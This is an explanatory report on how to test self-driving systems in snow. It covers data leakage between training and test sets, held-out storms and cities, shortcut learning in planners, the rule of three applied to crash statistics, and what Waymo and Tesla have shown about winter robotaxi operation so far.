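Assigning frames at random, the simplest way to set data aside for testing, works badly for driving because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. According to *LiSnowNet*, scans in the Canadian dataset CADC come in sequences of about 100 consecutive frames. If a random 80 per cent of frames go to training and the rest to testing, 96 per cent of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2).

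A program that can't detect anything could pass a test if the test scans were recorded moments before or after its training scans. Suppose it stores every training scan with its labels, finds the stored scan most similar to the new one, and copies the boxes. If the test car drives at 20 km/h and scans ten times a second, a parked car shifts by 56 centimetres relative to it between scans. For a parked car 4.5 metres long, the overlap between the copied box and the true box is about 78 per cent of their combined volume, which is enough to pass the 70 per cent threshold in Anand and colleagues' lidar tests. In the next storm, on another street, the program would draw boxes where there are no cars.

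Large networks can also memorise, so the same flaw can inflate their scores. It may have inflated the scores of Gohari and colleagues' fine-tuned detector.

Training and test sets can share streets as well as storms. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined datasets for training networks to map lane lines and kerbs from a car's sensors. In one of them, Argoverse 2, about 45 per cent of the validation samples and 42 per cent of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. The overlap in nuScenes is even larger. Both datasets put each recorded sequence in only one set, but different sequences can cover the same street. This overlap would be especially misleading in snow, because a network that had memorised the position of a buried lane line would appear to have detected it.

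### Holding out storms, cities, winters and vehicles

The remedy is to keep whole groups of recordings out of training and use them for testing. If a whole storm is held out, the system cannot rely on recognising the same snow, traffic and parked cars. Holding out a city also removes familiar streets and local ploughing habits. Holding out a winter guards against things that last a season, such as roadworks, and holding out a vehicle guards against quirks of one car's sensors, such as a scratched lens or slightly tilted lidar.

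The right test depends on what the developer wants to claim. A company that will keep driving in Buffalo can fairly test on familiar Buffalo streets in a new storm. If it wants to start driving in Denver, it should test on a city that the system has never seen.

The split that Naumann and colleagues made at NVIDIA is a good model for keeping training, validation and test locations separate. They divided the map into cells and grouped driving sessions that passed through the same cell, either directly or through a chain of other sessions. If one car drives from A to B, another from B to C and a third from C to D, all three sessions belong to the same group, although the first and third cars never share a street. They then assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. Some groups were so large that it was hard to reach the intended shares of 96, 2 and 2 per cent.

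This rule doesn't keep storms or vehicles separate between training and test data. A storm can cover several hundred kilometres, so the same one could appear in both on different streets. The snow test is also small. Two per cent of 8,192 hours is about 164 hours, of which 5 per cent, or about 8 hours, would be on snow or ice.

Eight hours cut into 20-second pieces make nearly 1,500 clips. If these came from four storms, with a correlation of 0.1 between clips from the same storm, as in the earlier example, they would carry as much information about a failure rate as 39 independent clips. If the system failed on 20 per cent of the clips, its true failure rate could be between about 7 and 33 per cent.

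A developer with data from only a few storms can use each storm for testing in turn. With ten storms, it trains ten models, each on nine storms, and tests each model on the storm left out. This takes ten training runs, but it also shows how much the results vary between storms.

Testing a planner on streets from its training data doesn't always inflate its score. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a camera-based planner in Pittsburgh after training it with and without recordings from the city. The version trained without them scored 42.7 out of 100, and the other scored 39.0. A similar test with two simulated towns gave 61.2 and 61.0. Memorised streets therefore explain little of this planner's performance. Oddly, though, less data gave a higher score, and chance variation as large as that difference could hide a small effect of memorisation.

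### Testing on another team's snow

Training on one team's recordings and testing on another's is a stricter test, because the storms, roads, vehicles and sensors all change at once. Park and Shim trained their snow filter only on WADS, the Michigan dataset, then ran it on CADC and on their own recordings from Inje in South Korea, Luleå in Sweden and Copenhagen. On the new recordings, an older filter with hand-written rules removed most of the real objects along with the snow, because its settings did not suit the new lidar. The trained network removed the snow and kept road edges and upright structures, though it sometimes deleted roadside leaves.

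This is encouraging, but Park and Shim judged the transfer by eye because CADC has no labels for individual snow points. They could calculate scores only for WADS, and those scores support only part of their claim that their network is more accurate and faster than the best existing filters. Their network found 92 per cent of the snow points, compared with 84 per cent for the network from *LiSnowNet*. But about a third of the points it removed were not snow, compared with 5 per cent for the older network, which was also more than four times as fast.

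Yan and colleagues tested their trained model on other benchmarks, where its gains were much smaller. On their own benchmark, ObsDriveBench, it beat the general model they had started from by 19 to 35 points. On nuScenes camera images with artificial snow, it led by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, and in real rain, with lidar added, by 1.2 points. The benchmarks use different questions, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but much of the improvement may be specific to the original dataset and its tasks.

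A detector may score poorly on another team's snow data for reasons other than snow. Suppose it scores 80 in clear weather and 70 in snow on its original dataset, but 50 in clear weather and 40 in snow on the other team's. Snow lowers its score by 10 points on both datasets. The 30-point drop between datasets comes from the new sensor, the new roads or some other difference.

### The same street with and without snow

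Recording the same place in both kinds of weather removes most of these other differences. The 2025 dataset CADC+ provides paired clear and snowy sequences, according to *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah, 2026).

According to *Beyond the Snowflakes*, work on CADC+ found that snow adds both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's training. These correspond roughly to the missing and unfamiliar signals described earlier.

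Pairs also show which failures snow causes. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian at 10 of 100 places in clear weather and at 25 in snow, and 7 of those places are the same. The cause at those 7 is probably something other than snow, such as a parked van that half hides the pedestrian. That leaves 18 places where the detector fails only in snow. The 3 where it fails only in clear weather give an idea of how much the results vary by chance. Real pairs are never exact, because traffic and parked cars change between visits.

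### Performance as the snow thickens

Another test is to sort recordings by how heavily it was snowing. The earlier formula for lidar echo strength predicts how much detection range should shrink as visibility falls. A detector whose range roughly follows that curve is probably using most of what the lidar records.

A sudden collapse in performance at one level of snowfall suggests a different problem. The training data may have contained no heavier snow, in which case adding some should let the system cope with heavier snowfall before it fails. If performance still collapses at the same level, the cause is more likely to be a fixed limit, such as echoes from snowflakes overwhelming the sensor or a filter that starts removing real objects.

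These curves can be misleading. *Beyond the Snowflakes* counted the snow points in each scan and grouped the scans into snow levels with similar numbers of cars. On WADS-3D, the paper's newly labelled version of WADS, five detectors of different designs all scored higher as the snow thickened. Scores on CADC also rose, though less steadily.

Filtering the falling snow out of WADS-3D raised scores by an average of 6.7 per cent, but the scans from heavy snow still scored higher. Whether a detector found a car depended mainly on how many laser points the car returned and how far away it was, while snowfall intensity had almost no influence. Cars in heavy snow returned more points. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that snow lying on a car makes it larger and scatters laser light in all directions, while bare paint reflects much of it away from the sensor. The scans come from only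 about 20 sequences, so the heaviest snow may also have happened to fall where cars were easier to detect.

The invented figures below show how such a mix can reverse a trend.

| | Near cars found | Far cars found | All cars found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 |
| Heavy snow | 51 of 60 (85%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 61 of 100 |

Heavy snow makes the detector worse at both distances, but its overall score rises because more of the cars are near. A fair comparison uses cars at similar distances. Also matching cars by the number of laser points would hide part of the snow's effect, because snow does harm partly by reducing that number.

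Tests should also compare results with and without snow on the ground. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) sorts CADC's sequences into four levels of snowfall and, separately, by whether snow covers the road. A tracker that fails on snow-covered roads even in light snowfall has a different problem from one that fails only in heavy snowfall.

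### New combinations and altered routes

Zheng and colleagues' experiment with missing manoeuvres, described earlier, tested whether a planner could recombine familiar parts, but only in open loop. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has models drive 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one thing, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked vehicle standing in an unexpected position. In one type of scene, pedestrians cross while the car is steering around a construction site, which combines two situations that probably appeared separately in the models' training data.

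The table shows how often the four strongest learned models succeeded.

| Model | Normal routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based program has access to the simulator's own data, and the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenes. Its score shows that a car can complete the altered routes, but not that they are as easy as the originals.

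The models did worst when a scene required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 70 per cent there. Poor perception can't explain this, because the simulator gives PlanT the true position of every object. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of all four models fell from nearly perfect to zero, including that of TransFuser++, which has lidar and so did not have to rely on the picture.

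A snowbank across the road could cause the same failure. It is solid and easy for lidar to detect, but a model that stops only for the kinds of obstacle in its training data might drive into it. This is an inference, because Gerstenecker and colleagues describe changes in objects and behaviour, not weather.

### Good scores from the wrong clues

A planner can do well in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own motion. Suppose the human driver keeps a steady speed in 95 per cent of clips and brakes at 2 metres per second squared in the rest. A planner that always continues at the current speed would hit anything that stopped in front of it. After three seconds it is 9 metres off in the braking clips, but its average error over all clips is only 45 centimetres.

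A shortcut is a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model treats such a clue as the reason. For example, a car that is already braking in a recording usually keeps braking, so a model can learn to use current braking as its cue to brake and then fail to start braking when it should.

Löwens and colleagues describe two studies that found this problem on nuScenes. In the first, a simple planner without cameras got competitive scores using the car's speed, its recent path and the route instruction. The second removed the recent path, and the scores were still surprisingly high. Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their model for this reason. The model still receives the current speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration, so its inputs show when the human has started to brake.

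Newer benchmarks are harder to pass this way, so Löwens and colleagues tried a stronger shortcut. They replaced a planner's live camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. This could show where the road and crosswalks were, but not the current traffic, the colour of the lights or the weather. They tested the planner on NAVSIM, which simulates one four-second plan from a real recorded moment, and on Bench2Drive, where the model drives whole routes in the CARLA simulator.

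| What the planner received besides its own motion and route | NAVSIM score out of 100 | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 2.4% |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Live cameras | 93.7 | 30.5% |

On NAVSIM, a planner using memories did almost as well as one using live images. It stopped at red lights it could not see, mostly because the recorded car was already braking when the test began. It also drove cautiously, which is enough to avoid most collisions within four seconds. The gap was wider on Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer, so neither helps for long. The gap also widened on a third benchmark, RealEngine, when testers added road users. The planner with memories then scored 28.1, compared with 53.8 for the one with cameras.

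In a snow test, the starting speed can be an even stronger clue, because the human driver has usually slowed to suit the road before the clip begins. A planner can then appear to have judged the grip just by holding that speed. Developers can check for this by starting the planner at a normal dry-road speed and measuring whether it slows down. They can also blank out the cameras, and if the score barely changes, the planner wasn't using them much.

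Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset focuses on difficult, rare scenes, which should make simple shortcuts less useful. Löwens and colleagues could not run their memorisation test on it because the dataset does not include the car's position.

### Looking inside the network

Testers can also examine a network's internal activity, as Jeon and colleagues did in the study described earlier. They trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity which square of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They then compared these probes with others trained on the raw input to find out what the network had added.

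The researchers also removed all other vehicles from the simulation, which should make driving easier, but the models left the road more often and made less progress. The models had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a guide, perhaps because the training scenes nearly always contained some. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data.

As mentioned earlier, the imitation model's signal for the dangerous vehicle became clear only in the last second before a collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in that time, less than a third of its braking distance on packed snow.

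To test whether better predictions would change the plan, the team altered the network's internal record of where another vehicle was going. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for a model trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a more advanced imitation model. Predictions therefore influence plans, but changing a prediction often leaves the plan the same. The team read the new plans from the network with another probe and did not have the car drive them, so it is unclear how many collisions better predictions would have prevented.

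The same method could help locate a failure in snow. If a probe detects the pedestrian in the network's activity but the car doesn't slow down, the planning is at fault. If a probe detects her only in the raw sensor data, the network has failed to extract the signal. If a probe detects her in neither, the sensor data may not contain the signal, although a more powerful probe might still detect it.

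### Does the system know when it cannot see?

A system that has generalised well should recognise when it cannot handle the conditions. ObsDriveBench tests part of this ability with questions about how well the camera, lidar or radar can observe a particular object. Yan and colleagues found that most models chose a cautious action in over 90 per cent of the questions about what to do in poor visibility, but were much worse at judging what each sensor could detect.

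NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 chose the right cautious action 99.6 per cent of the time, but it correctly answered only 12.2 per cent of questions about the sensors and 42.5 per cent of those about the safety of a proposed path. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models on the sensor questions, answered 54.5 per cent of them correctly. A model that always chose to slow down could do well on the caution questions without detecting any particular danger, so a fair test also needs scenes in which slowing down is wrong.

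After training on normal weather alone, Yan and colleagues' own model judged its sensors correctly in 65.4 per cent of questions about normal weather but only 37.1 per cent of those about snow. Further training on bad weather raised the scores to 68.0 and 63.5 per cent. The team used the source dataset's official split instead of dividing frames or questions at random, which should limit leakage between training and test data, but all the data comes from one dataset.

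If a system reports its confidence as a number, testers can check its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections in clear weather, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 900 are correct. If it is just as confident in snow but only 600 in 1,000 are correct, its confidence doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy and so would not prompt the car to slow down.

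### How a test set wears out

A test set gradually becomes training data if developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a model on the snow test described above, which is equivalent to 39 independent clips, and every version has a true failure rate of 20 per cent. The standard error of each result is about 6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured failure rates will on average be about 8 per cent, 12 points below the true rate. Real versions tend to fail on many of the same clips, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the developer tries more versions.

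Maghsoumi and colleagues trained networks to recognise weather in street images without training directly on the labels of those images, which they used for evaluation. However, they decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on the same images, so the labels still influenced the result. With 1,886 images, this probably adds less than 2 points to the reported accuracy.

Engineers can also make a test storm invalid as a test without training on it. If they study the system's failures in that storm, collect similar clips and fix the problem, a better score on it no longer shows how the system would do in the next storm. The developer should then move the storm into the training set and test on a new one. Using a separate validation set for everyday decisions and keeping a few storms unused until the final test helps prevent this.

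Public benchmarks have a similar problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on Fail2Drive's scenes but allow models pretrained on huge general datasets, because tracing everything in those datasets is impractical.

### From results to a diagnosis

The table lists the pattern of results that would point to each explanation. Several explanations can apply at once, and overfitting is more likely when there is little data.

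| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Error is low on the training storms but much higher on new ones, and extra passes over the data widen the gap | Overfitting | Stop training earlier or restrain the network, and see whether error on new storms falls |
| Open-loop scores are good but change little with the cameras blanked out, and driving fails when one familiar detail changes | Shortcut | Remove the suspected clue, such as the car's starting speed, and test again in closed loop |
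| Error on new storms stays high as training storms are added, and different models fail on the same clips | Missing signal | Add another sensor or clean the lens, and see whether the failures disappear |
| Error on new storms is high but keeps falling as different storms are added | Too little data | Add more storms and check whether the error follows the predicted curve |
| Performance holds up in new storms, cities and vehicles, declines gradually as visibility falls, and confidence falls with it | Generalisation, within the range tested | Test once on locked-away storms, in closed loop and with new combinations of events |

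## How many miles in snow would show that a system is safe?

It would take tens or hundreds of millions of miles in snow to show, from its driving record alone, that a system causes no more deaths in snow than human drivers do. Training may take far less driving, because nearly every clip of a person driving in snow contains something to learn, whereas a mile without a crash is only slight evidence that crashes are rare. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a large fleet could collect useful evidence about them within a winter or two. Waymo publishes a long record of driverless miles, but they come from cities with hardly any snow.

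### The rule of three

Suppose a system crashes at an average rate of r per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

If r were high, a long run without a crash would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which the chance of such luck is below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the crash rate after n crash-free miles is no higher than about

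3 / n

This is the rule of three. A thousand miles without a crash would rule out only rates above about three crashes per thousand miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a system would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. That is 11 million hours of driving, compared with the earlier rough estimate of 80 to 830 hours to halve a planner's path error in snow.

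If 5 per cent of a fleet's miles were on snow, as in NVIDIA's recordings, the fleet would have to drive 5.5 billion miles to collect 275 million on snow. In the earlier example of a town with one blizzard a year, blizzards accounted for 0.07 per cent of driving. At that rate, the fleet would have to drive about 400 billion miles to collect 275 million in blizzards. These totals are only illustrations, because a developer can send its cars to where the snow is.

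A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the system was no worse than human drivers. If the system is really 20 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating any advantage.

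### Injury crashes are easier to count

Waymo estimates on its safety data page that human drivers in its five main cities are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a system would need to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash to show that its crash rate there was no higher than that. If 5 per cent of a fleet's miles were in snow, it would have to drive 16 million miles in total. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so a fleet of that size would need about four weeks.

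Kalra and Paddock's figure for injuries is 3.9 million miles, nearly five times as many, because they used the national rate of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. City streets have more crashes, and Waymo's estimate also allows for crashes not reported to the police.

Showing that a system is safe takes more miles when the measure is serious-injury crashes. Human drivers have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, so the system would need about 14 million miles in snow, or 286 million miles of driving in total.

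However, a test that allowed no injury crashes would fail many good systems. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A system with the same rate in snow would still have a 41 per cent chance of at least one injury crash in 800,000 miles. A better test would be longer and allow some crashes. At the human rate, 4 million snow miles would produce about 15 injury crashes. A system could have up to eight and still show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. One that matched Waymo's current rate would have fewer than three on average, so it would almost certainly pass.

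### Counting storms instead of miles

All these figures assume that miles are independent, but miles driven in the same storm are correlated, as are training clips recorded in it. If a system handles dry, powdery snow but fails when rain freezes on the road, a million miles on powdery snow would not reveal the weakness.

A cautious tester can apply the rule of three to whole storms. After 60 blizzards without a crash, up to one blizzard in 20 could still be of a kind that the system can't handle. With 13 blizzards a winter in the contiguous United States, even a fleet that drove in all of them would need nearly five winters to reach 60. Lowering that upper limit to one blizzard in 100 would take 300 crash-free blizzards, or about 23 winters. The cars would also have to drive enough in each storm for a weakness to show.

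Counting each storm as a single observation is probably too pessimistic for a system whose failures have little to do with the storm, such as occasional errors in predicting what pedestrians will do. The number of independent observations is somewhere between the number of storms and the number of miles, and a developer could estimate it from how unevenly the system's near-collisions are spread among storms.

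### How often do people crash in snow?

A fair test compares the system with human drivers in the same snow, but their crash rate there is uncertain. The best figure for severe conditions probably comes from American interstates. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* reports that Khattak and colleagues found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres during snowstorms, about 14 times the rate of 0.41 in clear weather. This figure is useful because it accounts for how far people drove, but the rate may differ on city streets, where traffic is slower.

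Other studies give much smaller increases. Black and Mote (2015), in *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities*, matched periods of snow, sleet or freezing rain in 13 American cities with dry ones. They found 19 per cent more crashes and 13 per cent more injuries. These figures aren't adjusted for traffic, and people drive less in bad weather. If traffic fell by 30 per cent, for example, 19 per cent more crashes would mean about 70 per cent more crashes per mile, close to the increase of 70 to 80 per cent that Gamerdinger and colleagues give for rain and snow.

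Crashes in snow are also less severe on average, presumably because people drive more slowly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2016) found 31 per cent fewer injuries and 47 per cent fewer deaths per crash on snow-covered roads. Bad weather can still make driving deadlier overall. NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina, reports that the risk of a fatal crash is 1.34 times as high during precipitation and 2.46 times as high during heavy precipitation, though these figures combine rain and snow.

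The table shows how much the choice matters. The last two rows come from multiplying the crash rate by the AAA Foundation's severity figures, which is only a rough way to combine them.

| Assumed human crash rate in snow | Snow miles needed without an injury crash | Snow miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the average, with the usual severity | 800,000 | 275 million |
| 1.75 times the average, with less severe crashes | 660,000 | 300 million |
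| 14 times the average, with less severe crashes | 80,000 | 36 million |

The higher the human injury rate, the fewer miles it takes to show that a system does no worse. A system that only matched human drivers in a snowstorm might need just 80,000 miles to show this, even though it would be about ten times as likely per mile to injure somebody as an average driver in ordinary weather. Regulators have to decide whether that is good enough. They could reasonably require the system to match that ordinary-weather rate instead, since a robotaxi company can choose not to drive in snowstorms.

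Measuring the human crash rate in each storm would require better traffic data. Waymo's human mileage figures are annual averages, so the company can't adjust them even for the time of day. Roadside traffic counters could help if someone matched their readings with crash reports and weather records hour by hour.

### Do old miles count for new software?

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini (2025), a specialist in software reliability, notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND report's reasoning requires both the system and the way people use it, including the environment, to remain unchanged. A software update or a move from Phoenix to Denver breaks that assumption.

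Waymo combines miles from all its software and hardware versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, and that researchers studying automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' versions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has prevented so far. Pooled miles are weaker evidence about the latest version, because an update that improves driving on average could still make it worse in snow.

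Counting only the current version's miles would be too strict, especially for snow, because a version released in April and replaced in October might never have driven in it. A developer could instead replay its recorded snow drives through the old and new versions. The old miles remain good evidence where the two versions' plans are nearly identical, but the developer needs new tests where they differ.

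### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's data page lists 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

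The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the companies' crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Many of the others were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

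This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average human driver where they operate. But IIHS studied only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and Waymo states that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so Waymo's comparison leaves out snow for both the cars and the human drivers.

Even if the data included a little snow, a much higher crash rate in snow would barely change the average. Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles. If one mile in 1,000 had been in snow and the cars had crashed there ten times as often as elsewhere, that would have added fewer than two crashes, or about 1 per cent. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman said that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down edge cases.

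Robotaxis' safety advantage over human drivers may also be smaller in snow, because even a careful robotaxi can do little about a driver behind it who slides on ice. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often.

The total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million only by coincidence. Their figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Waymo may not have been at fault, but its comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare death rates.

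Small samples can mislead in a new city, and they could do the same in a first winter. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin, based on limited driving up to 2024, was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Waymo's later figures, which cover 21 million miles there, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but chance probably explains much of the change.

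### Ways to need fewer miles

Near-misses happen much more often than crashes, so a tester can measure their rate in far fewer miles. This works only if near-misses predict crashes, and the relationship is different in snow. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead and brakes at once. On dry asphalt it stops with about 6 metres to spare, which counts as a near-miss. On packed snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it hits the obstacle at nearly 40 km/h. A system could have fewer near-misses in snow than on dry roads because more close encounters end in crashes. The tester would have to measure how much of the available grip each manoeuvre used and use snow data to re-establish the link between near-misses and crashes.

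Testers can simulate dangerous moments more often than they really occur and then adjust the crash rate to compensate, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a car ahead spins on ice in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the tester makes it spin in half the simulated ones. Spins are then 50,000 times as common as in reality, so each resulting crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 50 such crashes, the estimated real rate is one crash per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

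Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a more advanced version in *Nature* in 2023. They used reinforcement learning to train the simulated traffic to manoeuvre dangerously at the moments that would reveal most about the system's safety, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the estimated crash rate depends on knowing how often dangerous events really happen. If cars spin ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate from spins is ten times the estimate. The method also misses any danger that the simulator leaves out, and the simulated snow has to affect the sensors and tyres realistically.

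Waymo has used simulation in a simpler way, by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, a city near Phoenix. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Researchers could do the same with fatal crashes in snow. This would show whether the system avoids human mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones, such as stopping in a whiteout where a person would have kept moving.

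On a test track, engineers can repeat a rare situation as often as they like. By the rule of three, 300 successful runs over a patch of black ice would show that the system fails there less than 1 per cent of the time. If a car meets such a patch once in 10,000 snow miles, black ice would cause less than one failure per million snow miles. This holds only if the track resembles real roads and the 300 runs vary in speed, ice and traffic. The calculation also covers only one danger, and a hundred dangers with the same limit could together cause up to 100 failures per million snow miles.

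A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Each claim in the argument rests on test results or on narrower claims. Waymo describes its own safety case only in outline. The overall claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides possible hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria for each group and checks the evidence before release. It also has the process analysed independently.

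For snow, a safety case could combine operating limits with driving skill. Suppose a car recognises 99 per cent of the conditions it can't handle and stops safely each time. If it would crash 100 times per million miles in those conditions, the limits reduce that to once per million. But this holds only if the conditions it misses are no more dangerous than the rest. Black ice is hard to detect and hard to drive on, so the real crash rate could be much higher.

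Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain even with such methods. They recommend pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. In winter, this could mean starting with light snow at low speed and allowing heavier snow only after the system has done well in enough separate storms.

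## What have robotaxi services done in snow, ice and floods so far?

As of early December 2026, no American robotaxi company appears to have published evidence that its cars can carry passengers through heavy snow without a driver. Floods are better documented. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 after one of them drove into deep water, but floods still left its cars stuck in Atlanta later that month and in San Francisco in November. Much of its response has been to keep cars off the road in bad weather.

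### Waymo's winters

Waymo has tested in cold weather since 2012. In October 2025, it described a four-step method: study the different kinds of snow, build one system for all cities, validate it, and open service with rules about when the cars may run. The company said it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also said its software could distinguish snow, slush, ice and bare road, and would slow the car when it detected poor traction. Waymo published no error rates for these functions.

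By the earlier estimate, a comparison with human drivers' injury crashes would require 80,000 to 800,000 snow miles. Waymo's total snow mileage was at best near the bottom of that range, and people were presumably at the wheel for most of it.

In 2025, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told Smart Cities Dive that the company had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in falling or standing snow. A spokesman said Waymo would pause service when its technology could not handle the weather. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, thought Waymo should collect data through all four seasons in the Northeast before carrying paying riders there.

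Waymo tested in several snowy cities the following winter, and in March it released footage from six places. Hunt (2026) reports that the Philadelphia clip shows a car on a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street, and that the cars faced harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. The footage shows that the cars can drive on some snowy streets, but Waymo chose the clips, and they don't show how often a human had to take over.

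Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026, inviting riders from a waiting list, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. In early March, its test cars there still had people in the driver's seat, so the service opened before driverless cars had operated through a full winter in the city. On 23 November, Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reported that Waymo was still testing in snow. There appears to be no detailed public account of how its cars performed in Denver's first storms of the season or whether the service paused for them.

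The city has little power to find out, because state law prevents Denver from issuing permits for the cars or requiring Waymo to share data, officials told a council committee in November, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. The state's permit classifies the cars as "luxury limousines", and Waymo certified that its technology was safe by ticking a box. Police knew of four minor crashes involving Waymo's 60 cars in Denver, none of them Waymo's fault, but that count doesn't show how the cars perform in snow. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, answered "We'll see" when asked whether the cars would be safer than human drivers in Denver's bad weather, KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* reports.

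Detroit may provide more evidence. According to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), Waymo began testing there without anyone at the wheel in October 2026. Rides are only for employees at first, and there is no date for a public service.

### Tesla in Detroit

Tesla owners can use FSD in snow, but only as driver assistance. The company's Cybercab robotaxi is designed to have no steering wheel or pedals. In early November 2026, Tesla began testing about two dozen Cybercabs around Detroit, with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026), from the incident registry The Machine Record. Tesla has announced no date for a public service there, and there appears to be no documented case of Tesla running a driverless service in snow.

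WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents Detroit as a contest between Tesla's cameras and Waymo's combination of sensors. A winter without crashes would not show which system handles snow better, because Tesla's test drivers can take over to prevent a crash and Waymo can keep its cars in the depot. To compare the systems, outsiders would need to know how often Tesla's drivers took over, how far each company drove in snow, and how heavy the snow was.

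### The flood recall and its sequel

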